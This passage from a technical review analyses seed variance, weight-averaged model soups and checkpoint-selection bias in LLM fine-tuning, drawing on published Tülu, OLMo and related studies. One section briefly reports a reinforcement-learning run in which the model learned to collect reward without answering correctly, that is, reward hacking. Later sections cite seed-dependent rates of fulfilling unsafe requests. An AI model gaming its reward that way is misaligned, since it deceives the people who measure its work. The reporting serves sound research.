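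| Mix | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with generated answers | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.6 → 77.0 | 68.5 → 69.4 | 61.2 → 62.0 | 71.0 → 74.0 |
| B | 75.3 → 77.3 | 69.9 → 70.1 | 61.5 → 62.7 | 73.0 → 77.0 |
| C | 76.3 → 76.8 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 62.8 → 63.5 | 66.0 → 66.0 |
| D | 77.5 → 77.8 | 71.2 → 71.7 | 63.4 → 63.5 | 59.5 → 60.0 |
| E | 73.4 → 75.3 | 63.1 → 64.2 | 62.2 → 63.1 | 60.5 → 43.0 |
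| F | 77.1 → 77.9 | 69.9 → 70.4 | 63.7 → 63.7 | 73.5 → 74.5 |

The soup won 21 of the 24 comparisons, tied two and lost one. On the first three groups of tests, it beat the best single run by an average of 0.6 to 1.2 points. This is a demanding comparison, since the best of three runs usually beats their mean. The gain is unlikely to be just luck, because it was consistent across six data mixes.

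The soup for mix E answered 86 of the 200 GSM8K questions correctly, against 121 for the best single run, which contradicts Walsh and colleagues' statement that the soups always did at least as well as any single run. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the 17.5-point drop would be about 3.6 standard errors. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. Even if exactly one model had been right on 193 of the 200 questions, the most these totals allow, the drop would still be 2.5 standard errors.

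Picking the best of three runs probably raised the single-run score by a few points, but hardly by 17, so the drop is probably real. The soup had not broken down in general, since it improved on the other three groups of tests. The other two runs may have been much worse at GSM8K and pulled the average towards them, or averaging may have damaged this particular skill or the way the model presented its answers. The scores of all three runs would help to tell these explanations apart.

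The gains on GSM8K are much less certain than this loss. The largest, 4 points on mix B, is a difference of eight questions.

### OLMo 2: choosing what to carry forward

After mid-training, the team followed the Tülu 3 recipe and returned to selecting checkpoints. They searched for good settings with one seed, then trained up to four seeds with the final settings. They started RLVR for the 7B and 13B models from the highest-scoring DPO checkpoints. For SFT of the 32B model, they compared five learning rates and trained one extra seed at the best one.

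When a search uses only one seed per setting, a lucky run can easily look like a better setting. Walsh and colleagues list six trials for SFT of the 7B model. Three are listed with the same learning rate, loss and number of passes through the data, but they scored 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97, and the list gives no reason for the difference. If these are repeats with different seeds, their standard deviation is about 0.2 points. A trial with a lower learning rate and an extra pass through the data scored 49.76, so it can't be distinguished from them. The two trials that averaged the loss instead of summing it scored lower, at about 48.2, and this difference is probably real.

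The number of training rounds for the 13B model also depended on the results. After the first round of RLVR, it scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the team trained it again on GSM8K problems only, then on MATH problems only. Its GSM8K score rose from 82.3 after DPO to 87.4 in the final model, and its MATH score rose from 35.2 to 39.2.

With a different seed, the model might have scored well enough after the first round for the team to stop there. Measuring how much this procedure varies would therefore require repeating the decisions about further training as well as the training itself. The extra rounds may well make outcomes more similar by giving weak runs another chance, but one run of the whole procedure isn't enough to tell.

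### Olmo 3: merges in the base model

Ettinger and colleagues continued the practice with Olmo 3. They ran mid-training of the 32B model twice with different seeds, on 100 billion tokens each time, and averaged the two resulting models. They also list the individual scores of the runs behind two of the OLMo 2 soups, so each soup can be compared with its members' mean. In the table, the first number is the soup's gain over that mean and the second is its gain over the best member.

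| Group of tests | OLMo 2 7B (3 runs) | OLMo 2 32B (4 runs) | Olmo 3 32B (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.8 / +0.3 | +2.2 / +2.0 | +3.6 / +2.9 |
| Code | +0.1 / 0.0 | +0.8 / +0.5 | +0.9 / +0.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | +0.5 / +0.3 | +0.8 / +0.2 | +0.9 / +0.8 |
| Multiple choice, other | +0.4 / +0.3 | +0.4 / −0.3 | +0.4 / +0.1 |
| Generated answers | +0.4 / +0.3 | +0.4 / 0.0 | +0.5 / +0.5 |

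Ettinger and colleagues write that the Olmo 3 soup scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than the first run and 1.6 points higher than the second. But the scores they list are 66.8 for the first run, 65.4 for the second and 69.7 for the soup, which makes the gain over the second run 4.3 points.

All 15 soup scores are above the members' mean, and 12 are above the best member. The clearest case is mathematics in the 32B version of OLMo 2, where the four runs scored between 51.5 and 51.9 and the model made by averaging their weights scored 53.9. None of the runs was noticeably worse than the others, so the soup did not gain by diluting a bad one, and the gain fits the earlier curvature argument. A method can evidently raise the mean score by 2 points when the runs differ by less than half a point, so a higher mean is not evidence of lower run-to-run variance.

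Merging helped less in early experiments with the 7B version of Olmo 3, so the team used a single run for that model. Because they kept the soup only at the size where it worked better, the released soups give a somewhat favourable picture of the method.

The second run also added little time. At the reported 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, a mid-training run of the 32B model takes about 28 hours on 512 GPUs, and the team ran both at once on a cluster of 1,024. A single run on the whole cluster would have taken about 14 hours, so the extra seed added roughly 14 hours to a project that lasted 56 days, or about 1%.

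The two runs also offer a rough check on whether gains in the team's data experiments could be due to the seed. They differ by 1.4 points in mathematics, 0.9 in code and at most 0.6 in the other groups. While choosing the mid-training data, the team tested successive candidate mixes on earlier checkpoints. Between the first and third rounds, mathematics scores rose by 1.3 points and code scores by 1.0, about as much as the two seeds differ. By the fifth round, mathematics scores had risen by another 8.4 points, far more than that difference.

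The next stage trained the merged model on longer documents. Ettinger and colleagues used a single run and averaged its last three checkpoints, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921. They describe this as a follow-up to the success of the mid-training soup, but averaging checkpoints from one run does not remove that run's offset.

The mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during the long-document training, a larger drop than the soup's gain. Only the merged model went through this stage, so it is unclear whether it kept its advantage in mathematics over a single mid-training run.

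Ettinger and colleagues also averaged checkpoints just to monitor pre-training. For the 7B model, they could decay the learning rate to zero at intervals and evaluate the result. This took too much compute at 32B, so they averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart. They used the average to estimate how well the model would perform after decay, as in the experiments on constant learning rates.

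They also reduced noise in the benchmarks. Using the method of Heineman and colleagues, they compared how much scores fluctuated over the last 50 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 run with how much they differed between ten other models. They dropped tests whose noise hid those differences. One was BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which models usually swung between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. Dropping such tests makes scores easier to compare but doesn't reduce the variation between trained models.

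### Olmo 3: choosing and merging after fine-tuning

Olmo 3 Think is the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For SFT of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues trained with four learning rates in parallel, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. They selected the candidates that did best on their benchmarks and asked each one informal "vibe-test" questions. They then experimented with merging, and the final SFT model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates.

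This procedure combines selection on scores, human judgement and averaging. The informal questions might reveal faults that benchmarks miss, such as odd formatting or excessive repetition, but another group could not easily repeat that step. The merged models differ in learning rate as well as seed, so the merge is not a seed soup. The main results list only the merged model, so they don't show whether it beat its members.

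After the first release, the team also selected its best reinforcement learning run and trained it for another 21 days, from 750 to 2,300 steps, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on the chat test AlpacaEval. These figures come from one selected run, and a second run of the same length could end with a different balance of skills.

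### Three evaluations of one model

Olmo 3 Think samples its answers, so its scores vary between evaluations of the same model. Ettinger and colleagues measured this variation by evaluating 14 models three times each. The standard deviation averaged 1.48 points on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), 0.88 on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. The published scores of the 7B Think model are means of three evaluations.

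Those three evaluations all used the same weights, not weights from three training runs. Averaging them reduces the noise from sampled answers by a factor of √3, so the GPQA figure would fall from 1.48 to about 0.85 points, but averaging doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds.

It also doesn't reduce the data noise from a limited set of questions. On the 2024 AIME, the team took 32 answers to each question, and repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points. But the competition has just 30 questions, so for a model that gets about 77% of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions is up to about 8 points. A different set of 30 equally difficult questions could easily shift the score by several points.

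The overall average is also more precise than the scores on single tests. If the errors on the 14 tests the team measured are independent, their unweighted average would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points from answer sampling. The three 70B seeds of Tülu 3 had a standard deviation of 1.33 points on their 12-test average. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models and tests differ, but they illustrate how a score can be very stable when one model repeats the tests and still change considerably when the developer retrains the model.

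### The missing repeats

The strongest finding in these reports is that averaging separate mid-training runs usually raises the mean score, often above that of the best single run. For supervised fine-tuning, the only evidence is that the best soup and the best seed scored nearly the same at two model sizes. The teams did not report repeating any of these merges with new runs, so the results do not show whether merging makes the outcome more predictable.

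The existing runs could only begin to answer that question. Tülu 3's five 8B seeds can form two soups of two models each, with no shared members, in 15 ways. But those seeds already score within 0.3 points of one another, so averaging has almost no variation to reduce. At 70B, the seeds differ by up to 2.6 points, but there are only three runs, so any two soups made from them must share a member. A fourth run would allow a first comparison of two soups with no shared members. At the reported 50 hours on 64 GPUs, it would take about 3,200 GPU-hours.

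## How much is gained by choosing the best-scoring checkpoint

The Tülu and OLMo teams often kept whichever checkpoint or run scored highest. The winner scores above the average candidate, but its true advantage depends on how much of that lead comes from measurement noise.

### The winner is partly the luckiest

A candidate's score on a benchmark has two parts:

`score = true quality + measurement noise`

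A model's true quality is the score it would average over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The highest-scoring candidate is usually both better and luckier than average. Only its quality carries over to new questions, so its score tends to fall, and the expected fall is called the selection inflation.

Statisticians have worked out how far the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean. The expected lead is 0.85 standard deviations for three draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It grows slowly after that and reaches only about 2.5 for a hundred. If c is this number, σ_q the standard deviation of true quality and σ_e that of the noise, then

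`apparent lead = c · √(σ_q² + σ_e²)`

`real lead = apparent lead · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)`

If the true quality of ten candidates and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of one point, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the winner appears to lead the average candidate by about 2.2 points. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so the winner is really better by only about 1.1 points, half the apparent lead.

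The table repeats the calculation for ten candidates with other amounts of quality and noise.

| SD of true quality | SD of noise | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

An apparent lead of 1.6 points can be almost entirely real or almost entirely due to luck. To tell which, the developer needs an estimate of the noise as well as the ten scores, because the spread of the scores is about the same in both cases.

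Candidates normally answer the same questions, so their ranking depends only on questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. If two equally accurate checkpoints differ in this way on a share d of N questions, the noise that matters for choosing between them is, per candidate,

`σ_e = √( d / 2N )`

With d = 10%, this is 1 point on 500 questions, as in the example, and 3.7 points on 36. An unusually easy or hard set of questions still shifts the selected checkpoint's published score, in addition to the selection inflation.

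### When extra candidates do harm

The problem is much older than language models. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied small classifiers whose settings a developer tunes by minimising an estimate of their error. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tracked the estimated and true error at each tuning step. The estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the tuning had begun to fit random features of the sample.

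Cawley and Talbot also compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all its inputs with a version that has a separate setting for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with the best settings it can't do worse. Yet it made more test errors on 10 of 13 standard data sets, usually despite scoring better on the tuning criterion. On the heart data its error rate was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version. They conclude that such effects can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms, and that nobody should use the error minimised during tuning as an estimate of performance.

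In the simple model above, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality, because all the candidates are equally promising in advance. The classifiers were not equally promising, and neither are the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, since the early ones have had less training. Suppose an early checkpoint is truly one point worse than the last one, and the two differ on 10% of questions. Ignoring ties, the early checkpoint would score higher about 43% of the time on 32 questions, 29% on 300 and 4% on 3,000. A developer with a small validation set may therefore do better to keep the last checkpoint regardless of the scores.

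### Selection within supervised fine-tuning runs

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether selection does better than that. They collected 75 completed fine-tuning runs in 24 configurations, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained on roughly 2,700 examples of mathematics or commonsense questions. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run and 1,038 in total.

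The best and worst checkpoints of a run differed by a median of 3.5 accuracy points. This overstates what selection can gain, because some of the spread is noise. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of questions, the scores of 11 equally good checkpoints would spread over about 2 points by chance on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Another part of the spread probably comes from early checkpoints, saved before the model had finished learning, and a developer avoids those by keeping the last checkpoint.

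Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first keeps the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second, checkpoint agreement, finds the most common answer to each question across the run's checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that matches these answers most often, so it needs no answer key. The third keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the one that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers. They then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions.

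They first ran the comparison on 60 of the mathematics runs, with up to 305–313 validation examples. They repeated it on 12 newly trained commonsense runs, with up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. The table gives differences in test accuracy, in points, with 95% intervals.

| Runs and selection rule | All validation data instead of 32 examples | Gain over validation loss | Gain over the final checkpoint |
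|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

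More validation data helped, and both rules beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat the final checkpoint. With 32 validation examples, choosing by accuracy gave mathematics models that were 0.31 points worse than the final checkpoint on average. The deficit shrank to 0.17 points with 128 examples and 0.07 with 256, and it disappeared with the full set. The extra data seems mostly to have stopped the rule from choosing poor checkpoints, though the interval for the deficit with 32 examples (−0.71 to 0.06) just includes zero.

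Validation loss was a weak baseline. In the mathematics runs, the checkpoints selected by validation loss were 0.70 points worse than the final ones (−1.37 to −0.09), so a rule that beat it by 0.71 points was only about as good as no selection at all. A paper that compared a new selection rule with validation loss alone could report a solid gain that developers would not notice in practice.

The commonsense runs are a better test than the mathematics runs in one respect, because Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training and chose the checkpoints before testing. They analysed the mathematics runs after the fact. But the 12 commonsense runs cover only four configurations.

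### The same questions for choosing and reporting

Chang and colleagues also measured selection inflation directly. They split each test set into random halves, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. They averaged the results over 200 splits for each of the 75 runs.

On the half of the questions used to choose it, the best-scoring checkpoint beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points. On the other half, it led by 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain, 1.29 points, was therefore inflation. Luck alone could explain inflation of this size. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of questions, the best of 11 equally good checkpoints would be about 1.4 points ahead by chance on half of GSM8K.

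Agreement showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a lead of 0.28 points on the first half and −0.03 on the second. It still adapts to the particular questions even though it doesn't use their answers, so withholding the correct answers does not fully prevent inflated scores.

The split also weakens one possible explanation for the selection rules' poor results, which is that the validation and test questions differ in style. The mathematics validation examples came from the training collection and may differ from the test questions in this way. Random halves of one test set have no such mismatch, and selection still brought no clear gain.

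### An unresolved gain could still be a gain

In the mathematics runs, the interval for the gain from choosing by accuracy is −0.33 to +0.35 points. This is compatible with no gain, a small loss, or a gain of 0.3 points, which a developer might think worth running a few evaluations for. Chang and colleagues therefore call such results inconclusive rather than evidence that the selected and final checkpoints are equally good.

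Arguing for equivalence requires deciding beforehand which gains are too small to matter, and the study set no such margin. The data would support treating the two as equivalent on average if the margin were half a point, because the whole interval would fall inside it, but not if the margin were 0.2 points.

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint may help more when the validation set is larger. Chang and colleagues tested this on 12 of the existing GSM8K runs, using a new validation set of 1,024 distinct questions. The gain over the final checkpoint rose from −0.06 points with 32 questions to +0.35 with all 1,024. The interval for +0.35 is wide (−0.36 to 1.34) because the runs come from only four configurations, so there could be a useful improvement or none.

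Averages can also hide differences between recipes. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy did better than using the final checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and worse in 10. Chance would produce a split this even if selection made no difference in any configuration, but a mixture of real gains and losses could also produce it.

The learning rate fell linearly during training, which probably favoured the final checkpoint. Both checkpoint selection and weight averaging could gain more at a constant rate. The runs were also short (at most 756 steps), and none used reinforcement learning.

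### Why validation loss can mislead

Loss and accuracy can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose a test has four questions with two options each. An early checkpoint gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on two questions and 0.4 on the other two, so its accuracy is 50% and its mean loss is 0.71. A later checkpoint gives the correct option 0.95 on three questions and 0.02 on the fourth. Its accuracy is higher, at 75%, but so is its mean loss, at 1.02, because its one confident mistake adds more to the loss than the early checkpoint's two hesitant ones.

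Something similar seems to happen in fine-tuning when a model sees the same examples several times. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which fine-tuned agents for multi-step tasks, tracked validation loss in 11 runs and found it lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of them. Yet the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third pass or later. The comparison used 3,000 held-out questions, so large sampling errors are unlikely.

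Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026), in *TrialJev*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. They had less validation data, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on just 15 patients. In most of the larger models' runs, the loss began to rise after step 400 while accuracy stayed about the same. In one run the loss swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the team calls its minimum a noisy way to choose a checkpoint.

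The choice mattered little for those models. In two runs, the selected checkpoint came from step 200, and when the team later tested step 400 as well, accuracy changed by +0.30 and −0.14 points. The choice may have mattered more for their smallest model when it started without earlier medical training. The checkpoints chosen by the loss rule had a loss close to that of random guessing, although accuracy on the 15 patients later rose to 65–67% in some runs. Ibrahim and colleagues kept to their original rule and did not test the later checkpoints, so nobody knows whether those would have done as well on new patients.

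### Peaks in reinforcement learning

Selection looks more attractive in reinforcement learning, where performance can change sharply between nearby checkpoints. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with up to a billion parameters on mathematics problems, with three seeds per model and ten saved checkpoints per run.

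For the models trained on GSM8K, choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward beat using the last one in 6 of 12 comparisons (three models on four tests) and did worse in the other 6. It improved all three models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The largest differences, a gain of 5.0 points and a loss of 3.4, were on a test with a few dozen problems.

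Nguyen and colleagues propose a different signal, the model's average reward on the training questions on which it has recently been least certain. This requires no extra evaluation. Checkpoints chosen this way beat the last checkpoint in 8 of the same 12 comparisons, by up to 3.3 points. With that record and three seeds, the method could easily be only a little better than using the last checkpoint, or no better, although they describe it as consistently better.

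In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about experiments on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports a larger drop on retesting. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per data set. The best checkpoint, from step 750, scored 66.7% on the trivia test TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine. On 500 questions per data set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

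The peaks had shrunk by 11 and 7 points. With 36 questions, 11 points is four correct answers and 7 points is two or three, so a little luck is enough to explain the drops. The 95% interval for an accuracy near 50% is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500. Some nearby checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, but the version of the recipe that had looked best remained the best.

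Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints and 1,000 for reporting small differences. With 500 questions, the interval for a single score is about ±4.4 points. If two checkpoints answer the same 500 questions and differ on 10% of them, the interval for the difference between their scores is about ±2.8 points, which is still too wide to separate most neighbouring checkpoints of a healthy run.

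The size of the shrinkage is uncertain. Verma evaluated the same model twice, with 500 questions per data set each time, and got overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap is too large to come from sampling, and Verma lists possible causes such as a different question file, a different program for extracting answers or a change in the search tool. The book does not resolve the conflict and relies only on the ranking, which both evaluations support. The figures of 55.6% and 35.0% come from the evaluation with the higher average. If conditions also changed between the small test and that evaluation, part of the 7 to 11 points is unrelated to selection.

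### Averaging scores instead of picking a peak

A developer can compare two recipes by averaging the scores of the last several checkpoints of each run, instead of comparing their best checkpoints. The average estimates how good a typical late checkpoint is, and because it is a mean rather than a maximum, selection doesn't inflate either recipe's score. Unlike weight averaging, this method doesn't change the weights or produce a new model.

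Heineman and colleagues tested this on a common pre-training problem, in which a team trains small models on several candidate data sets and then trains the large model on the data set that gave the best small one. Decision accuracy is the share of data set pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order. The study compared models of 60 million parameters with models of about a billion on 25 data sets, which form 300 pairs.

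Scoring only each model's final checkpoint gave a decision accuracy of 68.9%, averaged over 30 benchmarks. Averaging scores over the last several checkpoints of the small models raised it to 70.7%, and doing the same for the large models raised it to 71.3%. The full gain of 2.4 percentage points means about seven more pairs in the right order and requires a few extra evaluations.

Individual benchmarks gained less. Decision accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 92.4% to 94.0%, but on MMLU it rose only from 91.5% to 91.6%. Heineman and colleagues write that averaging helped on all but two tasks, but their results for averaging at both model sizes show losses of at most 0.9 points on five tasks.

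Averaging also reduced the error on 20 of 30 tasks when small models were used to predict the benchmark results of a 13-billion-parameter model. When models were compared partway through training, a moving average of their scores predicted their final ranking better than a single checkpoint's scores did at almost every step.

A developer can also average each checkpoint's score with those of its neighbours and look for the best stretch of training, which makes it less likely that a checkpoint is chosen for one lucky score. But neighbouring checkpoints come from the same seed and are scored on the same questions, so averaging their scores can't replace testing on new questions or training with new seeds.

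### Where selection clearly pays

Selection works well when the candidates differ by much more than the noise, and the clearest example is a run that gets worse late in training. In one of Verma's experiments, the training reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy on held-out questions fell, because the model had learned to collect reward without answering correctly. Choosing by training reward would have picked some of the worst checkpoints. The search model also got worse late in training on questions that require several searches, and Verma suggests stopping earlier as one remedy. A developer who checks held-out accuracy and returns to a checkpoint from before the decline avoids a large, real loss in accuracy.

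The same response is appropriate for late overfitting, provided the developer measures the behaviour that matters. The experiments on validation loss show that loss can rise while the model's answers are still improving, which is easily mistaken for overfitting.

Choosing the best of several seeds can also help, but it requires extra training runs. In the three Greek-language runs, sampling error made up only about 15% of the variance in scores, so roughly 85% of the best run's lead would reflect a real difference. That estimate is very rough, but a failed run is easy to recognise even without a precise one. Among the five 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 seeds, the best scored about 0.2 points above the average, so the four extra runs would have gained very little even if that whole difference were real.

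For an ordinary fine-tuning run, these results support keeping the final checkpoint unless another one beats it by more than luck would explain. With ten alternatives, 500 questions and 10% disagreement, the lead must be about 3.6 points. If none of the ten were truly better, the chance of at least one reaching that lead would be at most about one in 20. With 5,000 questions, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points. The developer still needs new questions to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is, such as Tülu 3's separate set of unseen tests.

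## Whether selection removes instability or hides it

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model with five seeds and releases the run with the best benchmark score. To judge how stable this procedure is, we can imagine the team repeating it many times with five new seeds each time. Selection has removed some of the instability if the released models differ from one another less than single runs do. If they differ just as much, selection has only hidden the instability, because the public sees only the best run's score.

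Selection can do both at once, because a model has many traits and the team chooses on the basis of only a few.

### The variance left after selection

Selection makes the outcome more repeatable when the outcome is measured by the same score the team uses to choose. If that score is normally distributed and scaled so that single runs have a variance of 1, the best score of n runs has a smaller variance, v_n, which is 0.56 for three runs, 0.45 for five and 0.34 for ten. The best score varies less because it can be low only if all n runs are low.

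Now consider a trait that the team did not check, such as how often the model helps with harmful requests. Scale it to a variance of 1 as well, and let r be its correlation with the score across runs. If both are normally distributed and measured from their averages, the trait has one part that follows the score S and another that does not:

`trait = r · S + √(1 − r²) · E`

E has a variance of 1 and is independent of S. Choosing the run with the highest S reduces the variance of S to v_n but leaves E alone, because the choice ignores E. Across repetitions of the whole procedure, the trait therefore has a variance of

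`r² · v_n + (1 − r²) = 1 − r²(1 − v_n)`

With r = 0.3 and five runs, the variance is 1 − 0.09 × 0.55, or 0.95, of a single run's variance. The standard deviation falls by about 2.5%, too little to notice. If the team had averaged the weights of the same five runs, the variance would have fallen to 0.2 of a single run's, provided the trait changes linearly with the weights. The table compares other cases.

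| Correlation of the trait with the score | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Soup of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the score itself) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

When the selection score correlates only weakly with a trait, training more runs to choose from hardly reduces the trait's variation across released models. Selection also shifts the trait's average, by 0.35 standard deviations in the example with r = 0.3 and five runs. If higher-scoring runs tend to be slightly more harmful, the released models will be slightly more harmful on average and about as unpredictable as they would be without selection.

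An average of many benchmarks tends to correlate only weakly with any one of them. If m benchmarks vary equally and independently between seeds, each has a correlation of 1/√m with their average. The Tülu 3 team chose its best fine-tuning seeds by their average on 12 benchmarks, which would give a correlation of 0.29. Choosing the best of five seeds would then leave about 95% of the variance in any one benchmark. Real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together to some extent, so the remaining variance is probably lower.

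The formula also assumes that the scores contain no measurement noise. If noise makes up half of their variance, a model's true quality correlates at only 0.71 with its score, and choosing the best of five leaves 72% of the variance in quality. This much noise also multiplies the score's correlations with other traits by 0.71. An equal-weight soup avoids this problem because it doesn't use the scores.

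However, selection helps much more than the table suggests when some runs fail outright, because the scores are then far from normally distributed. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect made-up answers to questions. The seed also determined which 2,000 examples each run drew from a larger pool. Most runs reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and made-up answers) of about 0.97. Twelve fell below 0.70, several close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If one run in five fails, five new runs would all fail only about once in 3,100 attempts. Choosing the best of five would therefore almost eliminate this kind of failure, whereas a soup might include a failed run and perform worse as a result.

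### Similar scores, different behaviour

How much selection controls a model's other traits depends on how closely those traits follow the score, and that link can be weak. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites McCoy and colleagues (2020) as finding that models that differ only in their seeds can have nearly equal accuracy but generalise differently to unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that several models can satisfy a training objective equally well and still behave differently on data unlike the training set.

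In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, using six seeds. Word error rates ranged over only 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice, so selecting by the familiar recordings would have picked the worst of the six for Common Voice. That reversal may be luck, since 0.04 points is a tiny difference, but selecting on a test that barely separates the runs can't control an 8.57-point spread on other recordings.

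The study also gives a rough idea of how widely r can vary. For each run, Ginjala and colleagues divided the error rate of the worst-served group of speakers by that of the best-served group. The correlation between this ratio and the overall error rate was 0.94 for accent groups, 0.51 for ethnic groups and 0.004 for gender. By the formula above, choosing the run with the lowest overall error out of five would leave about 51%, 85% and 100% of the variance in these ratios, respectively. The correlations are very uncertain because there were so few runs.

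More training data reduced the seed's influence. In 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, the seed had a larger effect than a design change the team was testing. With 960 hours of more varied speech, this happened in only 6.

Safety behaviour can also vary between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the data, the share fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 requests.

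The models in this case seem to have sampled their answers, so chance in the answers adds to the effect of the seed. With 440 requests, this sampling has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five equally harmful models would have an expected range of less than 5 points. The observed range of 9 points suggests that the seed mattered too. But Fraser and colleagues singled out this case as the widest of many, so it overstates the typical spread. Fine-tuning also raised average harmfulness substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so a single run would probably have shown the right direction of the effect but estimated its size poorly.

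In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever option is already in place. They compared each model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to versions designed to trigger the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1. Three OLMo-7B models fine-tuned on the same instructions with different seeds scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45 on the knowledge test MMLU. Their scores for status-quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so two leaned towards change and the third towards the status quo. Three seeds of T5-11B all scored 0.51 on MMLU, but their scores for favouring their own group were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

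These are some of the largest differences among many biases. For the OLMo models, the median standard deviation across seeds was 0.08, and the standard deviation exceeded 0.2 for only two of the 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues call the effect of the seed modest and conclude that pre-training mainly determines the pattern of biases. When they swapped the instruction data between OLMo and T5, models with the same base still resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data did.

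That conclusion concerns the pattern across all 32 biases, so any single bias could still change a lot. A developer who cares about one bias therefore can't rely on the overall pattern being stable. The groups were also far from distinct. On a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of political and social values, found much less variation. The researchers trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Their agreement score is the Democratic share, from 0 to 1, of the model's answers that match either majority.

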